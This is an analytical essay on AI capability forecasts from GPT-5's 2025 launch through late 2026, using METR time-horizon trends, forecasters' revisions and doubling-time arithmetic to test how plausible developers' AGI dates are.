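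Many of the complaints that followed were about the product. OpenAI had removed older models, including GPT-4o, from ChatGPT without warning, and users disliked GPT-5's colder manner. OpenAI had also replaced the menu of models with a router, software that picks a model for each request. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) describes the separate backlash this caused. The router broke for part of the first day, which Altman said had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (post reproduced in Willison, 2025). Some performance charts in the launch video were also wrong, and Altman blamed tired staff, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT*.

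OpenAI gave paying users GPT-4o back within about a day. Altman later admitted that the company had "totally screwed up" parts of the launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*). But he also said that traffic from software developers had doubled in 48 hours and that OpenAI was out of chips, Futurism reported.

New Scientist wrote that GPT-5's modest gains suggested AI progress was slowing down, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was "hitting a wall". Newport's *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* contrasted that question with the "increasingly bombastic rhetoric" of technology executives. Bloomberg Government's opinion piece *OpenAI’s ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI* argued that executives come close to securities fraud when they sell investors a vision they know is out of reach.

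Karpf made a more careful case in *GPT5 and the end of naive AI futurism*, comparing GPT-5 to Apple's Vision Pro headset, which was very impressive next to a rival headset but a huge disappointment next to what its promoters had spent a year promising. Comparing GPT-5 with what was promised is a fair way to judge OpenAI's honesty, but it can't show whether AI is improving more slowly, because the promises could have been too high at any rate of progress.

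### GPT-5 on METR's trend

METR estimated GPT-5's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, about 1.5 times the 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. That was slightly faster growth than METR's original trend of one doubling every seven months, which would have given about 1.4 times over that period. The best rival, xAI's Grok 4, was at 1 hour 50 minutes.

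METR's later estimates for the same two models, on the larger TH1.1 suite, are 3.6 hours and 2 hours. Those figures imply that the horizon was doubling every 4.4 months, almost exactly the pace METR has since found for models released from 2023 on. At the time, METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) noted that AI's software abilities might have advanced faster than the long-term trend. METR later estimated 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and called the result "on-trend".

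GPT-5 also compares better with earlier generations than its reputation suggests. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* gives time horizons of nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. The horizon grew 33-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 27-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which the article describes as a relative slowdown. But the first step took OpenAI 34 months and the second took 29, so the doubling time fell slightly, from 6.7 months to 6.1.

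New Scientist's reporter based his conclusion on two older benchmarks, on which GPT-5's gain was smaller than GPT-4's. On one, the programming test HumanEval, GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 67% and GPT-5 93.4%. No model could have gained another 67 points because only 33 were left, but GPT-5 removed four-fifths of GPT-4's errors. On SWE-Bench Verified, a harder programming test, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% of problems and GPT-5 solved 65%.

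### How a release can disappoint while the trend holds

A new model looks like a bigger advance when more time has passed since the last one. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, it grows 18-fold in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5 but only 1.4-fold between o3 and GPT-5. OpenAI had released GPT-4o, o1 and o3 since GPT-4, so people who had followed those releases saw only a small improvement in GPT-5. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5*, quotes a commentator who thought o3 should have been called GPT-5. With that name, o3 would have looked like a large leap and the next model like a routine update.

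GPT-4 had also set a misleading standard for judging later releases. ChatGPT first ran on GPT-3.5, which was already old within OpenAI, and GPT-4 replaced it for paying users within four months. Those users saw the time horizon rise about eightfold that quickly, from 36 seconds to five minutes, because OpenAI was releasing work it had been holding back. By 2025 competition had forced developers to release models soon after training them, so they no longer had a backlog to release.

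OpenAI also chose to spend less on each answer, aiming for a very capable model that was cheap to run. Altman said the company could have built another giant model, but it was short of chips and would have disappointed the many people who wanted to use it. By Obsolete's figures, processing a million tokens (words or pieces of words) cost $37.50 on GPT-4 and $3.44 on GPT-5, about a tenth as much. Users with simple requests, such as a dinner recipe, had no reason to notice the change. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford therefore judged the model a small step for intelligence but a large one for ordinary people, many of whom had never used a reasoning model.

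Casual use also saturates, much as a benchmark does. Once a model answers nearly all of someone's everyday questions well, they will see little improvement on those questions from a better model. Altman made a similar distinction when he said that chatbots were "not going to get much better" but that AI models were still improving rapidly.

### Forecasts that moved out and then back

After the launch, some people moved their expected dates for advanced AI further away, according to *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, and some of them had better reasons than the general mood. For example, tdo pointed out that one version of the *AI 2027* forecast had the 80% time horizon reaching four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. He didn't expect any model released that year to close the almost tenfold gap, and none did.

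The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, also lengthened its estimates, but not mainly because of GPT-5. Eli Lifland's median date for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks had already moved from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, before GPT-5's launch, and reached 2035 in November. He said the changes came from corrections to the group's model, early results from a new one, and evidence that AI was slowing some programmers down. The group's new *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because it included a smaller AI speedup of research before that point.

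On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that AI agents would reach a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra withdrew her forecast in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, published in Planned Obsolescence, because she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Her new guess was more than 100 hours.

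METR's November figure of about 40 hours is at the upper end of her January range and less than half of her revised guess. She was right that 24 hours was too low, but her revised guess is so far further off, and she may have overcorrected after being surprised. The year isn't over, though, and the estimates of how long the tasks take humans are uncertain enough that the true figure could be close to 100 hours.

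The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts repeatedly. It defines an automated coder as AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its harder milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Median date |
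|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2032 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | May to November 2027 (all authors) |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mostly to METR's faster trend and to Opus 4.6. That model impressed Daniel Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their dates only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

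The large jump came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI's help alone made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. They had lengthened their forecasts in 2025 because they assumed AI would speed up progress only modestly, and that assumption proved wrong. They now also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

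These independent forecasts are now several months earlier than OpenAI's March 2028 goal, and they are for a more capable system that needs no human researchers. But since August the group has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible. A developer that slows down for safety could miss these dates without proving the forecasts wrong.

Other forecasters also changed their views. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a risk of AI takeover within a year. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. Many of these forecasters were responding to the same METR report, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond it, and if METR overestimated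 AI's share of the acceleration, their forecasts will share that error.

### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from several groups with what happened. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but were still too slow. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. His examples include:

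| What they forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
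| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 4% | 5.7% |

Todd expected faster AI progress than most, but he still forecast that FrontierMath scores would reach 97% only in 2030. He gives two reasons for the error. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old pace and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as trivial, when it can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

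Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, as Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, predicted it in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

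Forecasters did better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, against an actual 40.7%. The main exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where forecasters expected 62% and models reached 82%. Forecasters therefore did not always underestimate progress, and the errors Todd found were largest for longer-range forecasts and for things AI had never done.

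Forecasts about jobs and general ability have tended to miss in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists one hit among five settled predictions, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses include Altman's prediction that agents would join the workforce in 2025 and Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code. The five are a poor sample because they were chosen for being high-profile, but the results fit the gap between benchmarks and real work in Epoch's staff tests. Todd says that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

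Todd suggests that when company leaders predict something will happen in six months, we should expect it in six to eighteen months. It is unclear how to extend this rule to longer predictions. In March 2025, Anthropic expected powerful AI by early 2027. Allowing a delay of up to a year would make the latest date early 2028, while allowing up to three times the original wait would make it around the end of 2030.

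### The 2026 releases and the sceptics' case

Critics had called GPT-5 too small a step, but debate in 2026 was more often about whether developers were exaggerating their advances. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, it said the model was better than most security specialists at finding software flaws. Forecasters took it as a real jump but disagreed about whether it would last. In August, Lifland and his co-authors treated Mythos as ahead of Anthropic's long-run trend. To avoid mistaking one strong model for a faster trend, they lengthened their doubling time for the productivity gain from AI in coding to about 3.5 months, from the roughly two months that staff surveys implied.

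OpenAI's main releases got a more mixed response. METR did not consider GPT-5.6 Sol a significant advance on the best existing models. GPT-6 Astra impressed the ARC Prize Foundation but not the Epoch AI staff who gave it their own work. Both judgments of Astra were accurate, because the Foundation used a test with clear success conditions, while the Epoch staff judged how well it did a colleague's job.

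The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender (2026) argue that the press repeated AI developers' language about that summer's events. Their essay *「超知能」近づく？*, the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review's *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype*, discusses Anthropic's claims for Mythos, an OpenAI hacking incident at Hugging Face (a site for sharing AI models), similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta, and mathematical results announced by Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the essay, specialists who examined the events found much less than the coverage suggested. The hacking incidents, it argues, resulted from poor security, and the mathematics was less original than it looked.

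They also object to phrases such as "rogue model", which they think make a product seem powerful and shift legal and moral responsibility from the company to its software. They want policymakers to rely on independent experts and ignore the urgency that companies create.

The security objection has some force, because a model that gets into an unsecured system hasn't shown that it can break into a secured one. It may still have that ability, though, and controlled tests such as ExploitBench, on which Astra scored 100%, are better evidence than the incidents. The objection about mathematics is out of date, because within ten weeks of the essay AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis and, with a new construction, the Unique Games Conjecture. The argument about responsibility doesn't depend on how capable the models are, and becomes more important if they are very capable.

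Second Thoughts raised a different objection, to the AI Futures Project's February finding that progress was at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. That average relied heavily on benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. The criticism was good because the speed-up mattered most to the scenario. By November, however, the AI Futures Project calculated from METR's report that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. The reversal may be partly due to poor estimates in February, as well as rapid change since.

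### Whether GPT-5's reception predicted 2026

AI improved quickly in the year after GPT-5's release in August 2025, although the model's reception had suggested that progress was stalling. If the longest time horizon had kept doubling every seven months, as in the older trend, it would have risen from GPT-5's 3.6 hours to about 13 hours by September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. METR estimates Astra's horizon at about 40 hours, and the estimate would still be above 13 hours if the human task times behind it were too long by a factor of 2.3. FrontierMath scores also more than doubled between the end of 2025 and September 2026.

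A broken router and a famous name made GPT-5 look weaker than it was, but people have also overestimated new models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, and technology shares then lost a trillion dollars in value as people concluded that China had caught up. Mowshowitz considered R1 a good model but substantially behind the best. An appealing free app, a low reported cost and good timing had made it look stronger than it was.

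GPT-5's launch showed that many users valued GPT-4o's manner more than a higher score, and that software developers wanted a cheaper model. The launch may also have affected policy. Two days after the release, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote that "The Doomer narratives were wrong", and President Trump soon allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chips to China. Mowshowitz doubts that the launch caused this, since the administration had been pursuing market share for months.

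The alarm of November 2026 followed an eleven-week investigation, so it has a better basis than the gloom of August 2025, which followed a product launch. But it has not yet been tested against a year of later measurements. The AI Futures Project's median dates for a superhuman AI researcher fall by the end of 2027. Mowshowitz allows more time and would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

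## The rate of progress each date requires

To turn a trend into a date, a forecaster takes a measure that has been growing, carries it forward, and notes when it reaches a level that stands for the promised system. Most of the developers' dates rest on an argument of this form, which has four premises:

- growth: the measure keeps rising at a known rate;
- threshold: some level of the measure corresponds to the promised system;
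- transfer: a system that reaches that level on tests is about as good at real work;
- inputs: chips, money and research effort grow fast enough to sustain the rate.

If the four premises were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance of all four being true would be 41%. They aren't fully independent, since a shortage of chips would also slow growth, but a date that depends on all four is less certain than any one of them.

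### What each date takes for granted

Anthropic's early-2027 date barely depends on the inputs premise, because the company will run any model it finishes by then on chips it already has or has ordered. The date does require much faster growth than anyone has measured. In June 2026, Amodei made the growth premise an explicit condition, saying he expects powerful AI if scaling laws hold for another year or two. He takes the threshold and transfer premises for granted.

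OpenAI's goal for March 2028, an automated AI researcher, depends relatively little on progress in METR's tests transferring to other kinds of work. The system would do much of its work in programming and machine learning, the fields METR tests, under human supervision. Legg's forecast of Minimal AGI before 2028 sets a lower intellectual standard but depends on far more transfer, because it covers the mental tasks most people typically perform, including many that no program can check. Newsroom America reports that MIT Technology Review considers this kind of transfer the central question about METR's results.

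Hassabis's range of late 2028 to late 2029 depends on all four premises, and the threshold is the hardest to defend because no task length obviously corresponds to the ability to arrive at general relativity from what people knew in 1911. Google DeepMind's planning assumption for 2030 requires the least, only a reasonable chance that all the premises hold, and a 41% chance would be ample reason to prepare.

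### From a working week to a working year

If a time horizon doubles every d months, its value after t months is:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

H₀ is the horizon at the start. To find how long it takes to reach a threshold T, one rearranges the formula:

t = d × log₂(T / H₀)

GPT-6 Astra's horizon in September 2026 was about 40 hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 50 times as long, so reaching that threshold takes 5.6 doublings (the base-2 logarithm of 50). At 3.6 months per doubling, the figure reported from the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, this would take about 20 months, until May 2028. At the older pace of seven months per doubling, it would take until December 2029.

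These dates are for a 50% success rate on METR's tasks. If Astra's success falls off with task length as GPT-5's did, its 80% horizon is about 7 hours. For OpenAI's own research work, the estimates by Naam imply an 80% horizon of only about 12 minutes. The table carries all three starting points forward from September 2026, with a working month of 167 hours as a lower threshold:

| Starting point | Threshold | Doublings | Date at 3.6 months each | Date at 7 months each |
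|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours, 50% success, METR's tasks | Working month | 2.1 | April 2027 | November 2027 |
| 40 hours, 50% success, METR's tasks | Working year | 5.6 | May 2028 | December 2029 |
| 7 hours, 80% success, METR's tasks | Working month | 4.6 | January 2028 | May 2029 |
| 7 hours, 80% success, METR's tasks | Working year | 8.2 | February 2029 | June 2031 |
| 12 minutes, 80% success, OpenAI's work | Working month | 9.7 | August 2029 | May 2032 |
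| 12 minutes, 80% success, OpenAI's work | Working year | 13.3 | September 2030 | June 2034 |

The 40 hours and the 12 minutes differ in both the kind of work and the success rate, so the gap between their dates is not the delay between tests and real work. With an 80% success rate on both, that delay is a little over a year and a half at the faster pace.

The 12-minute figure is also the least reliable starting point, because OpenAI's researchers may have assigned some impossible tasks. Their 50% horizon, about 2.2 hours in October 2026, is more reliable. It would have to double 9.8 times to reach a working year. That would happen by September 2029 if each doubling took 3.6 months, or by November 2030 if each took five months, which is roughly the pace in OpenAI's own data from March to October.

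The same formula gives the doubling time that each developer's date requires. The next table uses the latest reading of each date, with October 2029 for the end of Hassabis's range:

| Start and threshold | March 2027 (Anthropic) | End of 2027 (Legg) | March 2028 (OpenAI) | October 2029 (Hassabis) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours at 50% to a working month | 2.9 months | 7.8 months | 8.7 months | 18 months |
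| 40 hours at 50% to a working year | 1.1 months | 2.8 months | 3.2 months | 6.6 months |
| 7 hours at 80% to a working month | 1.3 months | 3.5 months | 3.9 months | 8.1 months |
| 7 hours at 80% to a working year | 0.7 months | 2.0 months | 2.2 months | 4.5 months |
| 12 minutes at 80% to a working month | 0.6 months | 1.6 months | 1.9 months | 3.8 months |
| 12 minutes at 80% to a working year | 0.5 months | 1.2 months | 1.4 months | 2.8 months |

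In every row, Anthropic's date requires the time horizon to double faster than the current rate of once every 3.6 months. The easiest row requires a doubling every 2.9 months, a rate METR once found for models released since 2024. But under that row's threshold, a system that fails half of all month-long software tasks would count as powerful AI. If the threshold were based on tasks that take a working year, the horizon would have to double about once a month.

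OpenAI's goal requires a rate of progress close to the current trend on METR's tasks. The pace would have to be slightly faster than the trend if the threshold is a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person a working year, and could be slightly slower if it is an 80% success rate on tasks that take a working month. On the work OpenAI's researchers hand over, the time horizon would have to double about every two months or faster.

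Legg's date is two months before OpenAI's and requires similar rates of progress, though software tasks are a poor proxy for ordinary mental work. Hassabis's latest date is compatible with the current pace in every row except the last.

### Why the starting point and the threshold matter so much

Raising the threshold from a month to a year adds 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months at the current pace. Starting from results on OpenAI's work instead of METR's tasks, both at 80% success, adds 5.1 doublings, or more than 18 months. A doubling time of 4.4 months instead of 3.6 would have a smaller effect, moving the date for a working year at 50% success from May to October 2028.

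Measurement errors follow the same pattern. A 10% error in the doubling time, which is larger than ErnestScribbler found in any variation, would shift the May 2028 date by two months. If METR's human times were all off by his factor of 2.3, the starting horizon would be off by 1.2 doublings and the date by more than four months.

Larger changes in the doubling time can shift a date substantially, because they affect every remaining doubling. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Over eight doublings, that brings a date forward by a year. He also lowered his threshold for an automated coder from three years to one, which removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new rate.

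A slowdown also delays a distant threshold more than a near one. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, which *METR Time Horizons* reproduces, suggested a median of three years to AGI at the early-2026 pace but forecast a slowdown. Suppose the horizon doubles every 3.6 months until the end of 2027 and every seven months after that. Starting from 40 hours, it would reach a working year in September 2028, four months later than without the slowdown. Starting from 12 minutes, it would do so in early 2033, about two and a half years later than without it. The inputs premise is therefore a minor worry for someone who trusts METR's tasks as a guide to real work, but a serious one for someone who starts from Naam's figures.

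The formula also treats every doubling as equally hard, although Fithian found that METR's tasks hardly get harder between about 2 and 30 minutes. If the same is true of OpenAI's tasks, the 1.3 doublings from 12 to 30 minutes could take almost no time. That would bring forward the dates in the last two rows of the first table by up to about five months at the faster pace and nine at the slower one. The relationship between task length and difficulty is much less clear above 40 hours. Fithian recommends checking it again whenever a suite grows to include longer tasks.

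### The milestones Greenblatt set for 2026

In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published in November 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, considered what would have to happen during 2026 for Anthropic's prediction to come true. Anthropic had published few intermediate predictions, so he constructed some himself.

He first made the definition of powerful AI more concrete. He inferred that such a system could do virtually all AI research and development without human help, at least as fast as people do it now. It could also do virtually all the remote scientific work of any one company in most relevant fields, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. He would count the prediction as clearly false if AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027.

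He then worked backward from powerful AI arriving in March 2027, using the *AI 2027* scenario as a template. In that scenario, a comparable system appears in September 2027. He judged that AI in October 2025 was about four months behind the scenario, so the scenario's next 27 months of progress would have to happen in 17 months, about 1.6 times as fast.

Greenblatt's milestones refer to engineering tasks inside an AI company, which he expected to be harder than METR's. To convert, he halved METR's horizon. The last column of the table does the same with the longest horizons METR had measured by each date:

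| Milestone date | Speed-up of research engineers | Tasks AI completes more often than not | Halved METR horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | One day | 6 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks | At least 8 hours (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Many months | 20 hours (GPT-6 Astra) |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering | Virtually all | – |

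By this conversion, AI nearly met the March milestone for task length, reaching six hours of the required eight-hour working day. The June milestone was 80 hours, about ten times the halved Mythos figure, although METR could give only a lower limit for that model. If "many months" means at least three, or 500 hours, AI missed the September milestone by a factor of 25.

Halving appears to have been too generous, since the 50% horizons fitted to OpenAI's data were 51 minutes in March and about 2.2 hours in October. Anthropic's agents may have done better on Anthropic's own tasks, but to reach 500 hours they would have needed a horizon about 200 times as long as OpenAI's October figure.

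The speed-up of engineers is much harder to check, but some evidence suggests it kept up with the milestones. In August, Lifland and colleagues cited an April survey in which Anthropic's staff put their coding speed-up at four times on average, well above the March milestone of 1.8. They also cited a private estimate by Greenblatt of 1.7 times for all AI research labour, just below that milestone. Kwa's estimate of a more than twofold speed-up is compatible with the June milestone. Cotra's later estimate of a roughly tenfold labour uplift would put Anthropic ahead of the September milestone.

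Greenblatt expected large speed-ups to come once AI could do month-long tasks, but in 2026 the speed-ups seem to have come without that ability. One explanation is that the estimates are too high, which is plausible because several rely on staff judging how much faster they themselves work. Another is that researchers can work much faster by having AI do many short tasks at once and combining the results themselves. If so, task length is a poor guide to how soon AI will transform AI research, though it still matters for whether AI can do the research alone.

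The December milestone, full automation of research engineering, was not close to being met at the start of the month. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed or needed help with most day-long tasks, and Anthropic said that autumn that Opus 5.5 was far from replacing the company's engineers.

Measuring progress against the *AI 2027* scenario leads to the same conclusion. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to about 75%. By August, the AI Futures Project's estimate was 70% to 90%. Anthropic's date required about 160% of the scenario's pace, so these estimates put AI progress at between two-fifths and a little over half of the required speed.

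AI nevertheless improved faster than Greenblatt expected. He predicted that December 2026 would look much like his March milestone, and METR's trend then implied time horizons of 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours at 80%. GPT-6 Astra's are about 40 hours and 7 hours. He said beforehand that an outcome between his expectation and Anthropic's should lead him to expect earlier dates and Anthropic to expect later ones.

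He gave powerful AI about a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027. Even if AI had met every milestone through June, he would have raised that to only about 15%, because he expected delays after AI could do long tasks. METR compares AI with good engineers, but full automation requires AI to beat the best engineers at the hardest work. He also expected there to be many remaining skills that matter only once AI has taken over everything else. Powerful AI might take one to four more years after engineering is fully automated.

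In an earlier post on GPT-5, ryan_greenblatt thought AI was unlikely to be 80% reliable on month-long tasks by the start of 2028, and that even if it were, full automation of AI research was unlikely to follow in time. The first judgment now looks too cautious for METR's tasks, since AI would reach that level in January 2028 at the current pace. The second doesn't depend on how quickly METR's time horizons double, and nothing in them contradicts it.

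### Models in which AI speeds up its own development

A constant doubling time does not account for the possibility that better AI speeds up further improvement. Cotra writes that if the present acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Forecasters use timelines models to work out how strong this feedback would have to be.

Thomas Kwa built a deliberately simple one in February 2026, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It has two equations:

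S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = 1 / (1 + e^(−v(ln(C × S) − ln E)))

S is how efficiently software turns computing power into capability, and S′ is how fast S grows. L is human research labour, C is computing power, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. E is the effective compute (C times S) at which AI can do half of those tasks. The other letters are constants. α and ζ set the returns to labour and computing power, β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, and v sets how quickly AI takes over more tasks as it improves.

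The feedback comes from the term L / (1 − f). When AI does half of the tasks, people can put all their time into the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as much labour. When AI does 90%, each remaining task gets ten times as much, and at 99% it gets a hundred times as much. The extra labour raises S, which raises f further.

Suppose AI could do half of the tasks in January 2026 (f = 50%). Kwa's starting rates are fivefold growth a year in software efficiency and 2.6-fold in computing power, which together give 13-fold growth in effective compute. With a middle value for v and no feedback, f would reach 71% after one year, 86% after two, 94% after three and 99% after five. It rises more slowly near the end because going from 90% to 99% takes about as much improvement as going from 50% to 90%.

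Kwa ran the full model with many combinations of constants and got a median date in 2032 for more than 99% automation. That is later than in the example, where AI starts at 50%, the top of his 25% to 50% range. The full model also includes new ideas getting harder to find, and slower growth in labour and computing power around the end of the decade. He made several other assumptions that favour late dates, such as AI never doing every task. Only a combination of slow automation and steeply diminishing returns pushed the date past 2036.

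Feedback is fairly weak in this model because Kwa gives labour a small weight. With middle values, ten times as much labour multiplies research output by about 1.6, compared with 3.2 in Cotra's formula. This difference is one of the main reasons some forecasts give early dates and others late ones.

A tenfold labour uplift in the autumn would not fit Kwa's constants. It would mean that AI could already do about 90% of the tasks. Even if AI could do 50% in January and automation were the fastest in his range, reaching 90% would take a 27-fold rise in effective compute, and nine months at his starting rates give a rise of only about sevenfold. A threefold uplift would fit easily. If Cotra's estimate is right, the 2032 date is too late, but if the uplift is nearer threefold, the model may still be sound.

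The AI Futures Model is far more detailed than Kwa's, with 33 parameters rather than eight. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes its milestones, which run from full automation of coding to superintelligence. In the model, AI first automates coding, which speeds up research. It then develops better research taste than people, so it also chooses better experiments, which can speed up research much more.

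The model originally used METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need. One parameter sets whether each doubling of the horizon is easier or harder than the one before, and Kwa found that changing it could move the automated coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049. He doubts that time horizon is defined well enough for anyone to determine the parameter's value.

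In November the AI Futures Project combined this model with METR's finding about Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs in which AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026, and took the median of what was left. They compared the result with several simpler methods for predicting a superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
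| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, if progress becomes self-sustaining | Some time in 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The February date is the least reliable, because the remaining runs come from the edge of the model's original range of possibilities. The date became later when the group also required that AI had sped up progress by only 1.2 times in May. The group hasn't determined why its model was wrong.

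The other methods give similar dates, but several rely on METR's report or on what Anthropic's staff say about themselves, so those dates could all be too early for the same reason. The extrapolations of research taste, automation levels and labour uplift could also give dates that are too late, because they leave out further feedback.

Benjamin Todd made a similar extrapolation from Anthropic's automation data. Mowshowitz quotes his conclusion that Claude would be leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, and that research there would plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. These data are more direct evidence than task length because they concern AI research, the work that OpenAI's goal and Greenblatt's reading of powerful AI are about. Todd's extrapolation therefore largely avoids the transfer premise, at least for AI research.

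But Anthropic decides what counts as a task and how far AI has automated it, and outsiders can't check either. The result also depends on the curve used to extend the trend. If the automated share rises from 60% to 80% in a year, it reaches 100% a year later on a straight line. On an S-shaped curve like Kwa's, it reaches 91% a year later and takes about 3.3 years to get from 80% to 99%. The last few percentage points matter greatly for OpenAI's March 2028 goal if it means a whole research lab in a data centre, but much less if people still supervise the work.

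### If no task length amounts to AGI

A more basic objection to the doubling arithmetic is that no task length corresponds to AGI. People can work on projects of any length, so a system at least as capable should be able to as well. METR (2026) considers this a good argument that AGI would have an infinite time horizon, which no number of ordinary doublings can reach.

It is also unclear what long horizons mean. METR asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or do the whole project without any feedback. Its tasks involve no interaction with people, so they can't show which.

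One reply is that a threshold only has to mark a level at which the promised system would probably exist, even if that level isn't AGI itself. For a supervised AI researcher, a reasonable candidate is reliably completing tasks that take a person a month or a year of work, since a supervisor would normally review the work at least that often. The reply is much weaker for Hassabis's definition, because an AI could manage a ten-year construction project without ever forming a new scientific theory.

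The objection also doesn't imply that AGI is far away. If AGI has an infinite horizon, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially, and assuming a constant doubling time will give dates that are too late. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would fit into 36 months, ending in September 2029. Starting from 40 hours, the horizon would reach a working year in January 2028, compared with May 2028 if the doubling time stayed constant. Starting from 12 minutes, it would get there in December 2028 instead of September 2030. If each doubling took 10% longer than the one before, the dates would be November 2028 and May 2034. METR has little data on whether doublings will speed up or slow down.

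Because of these problems, the AI Futures Project looked for a measure with a clearer threshold. In August, Lifland and colleagues used the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumed that the amount above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that the factor was 2 at the time, that the amount above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would require a factor of 20. The amount above 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

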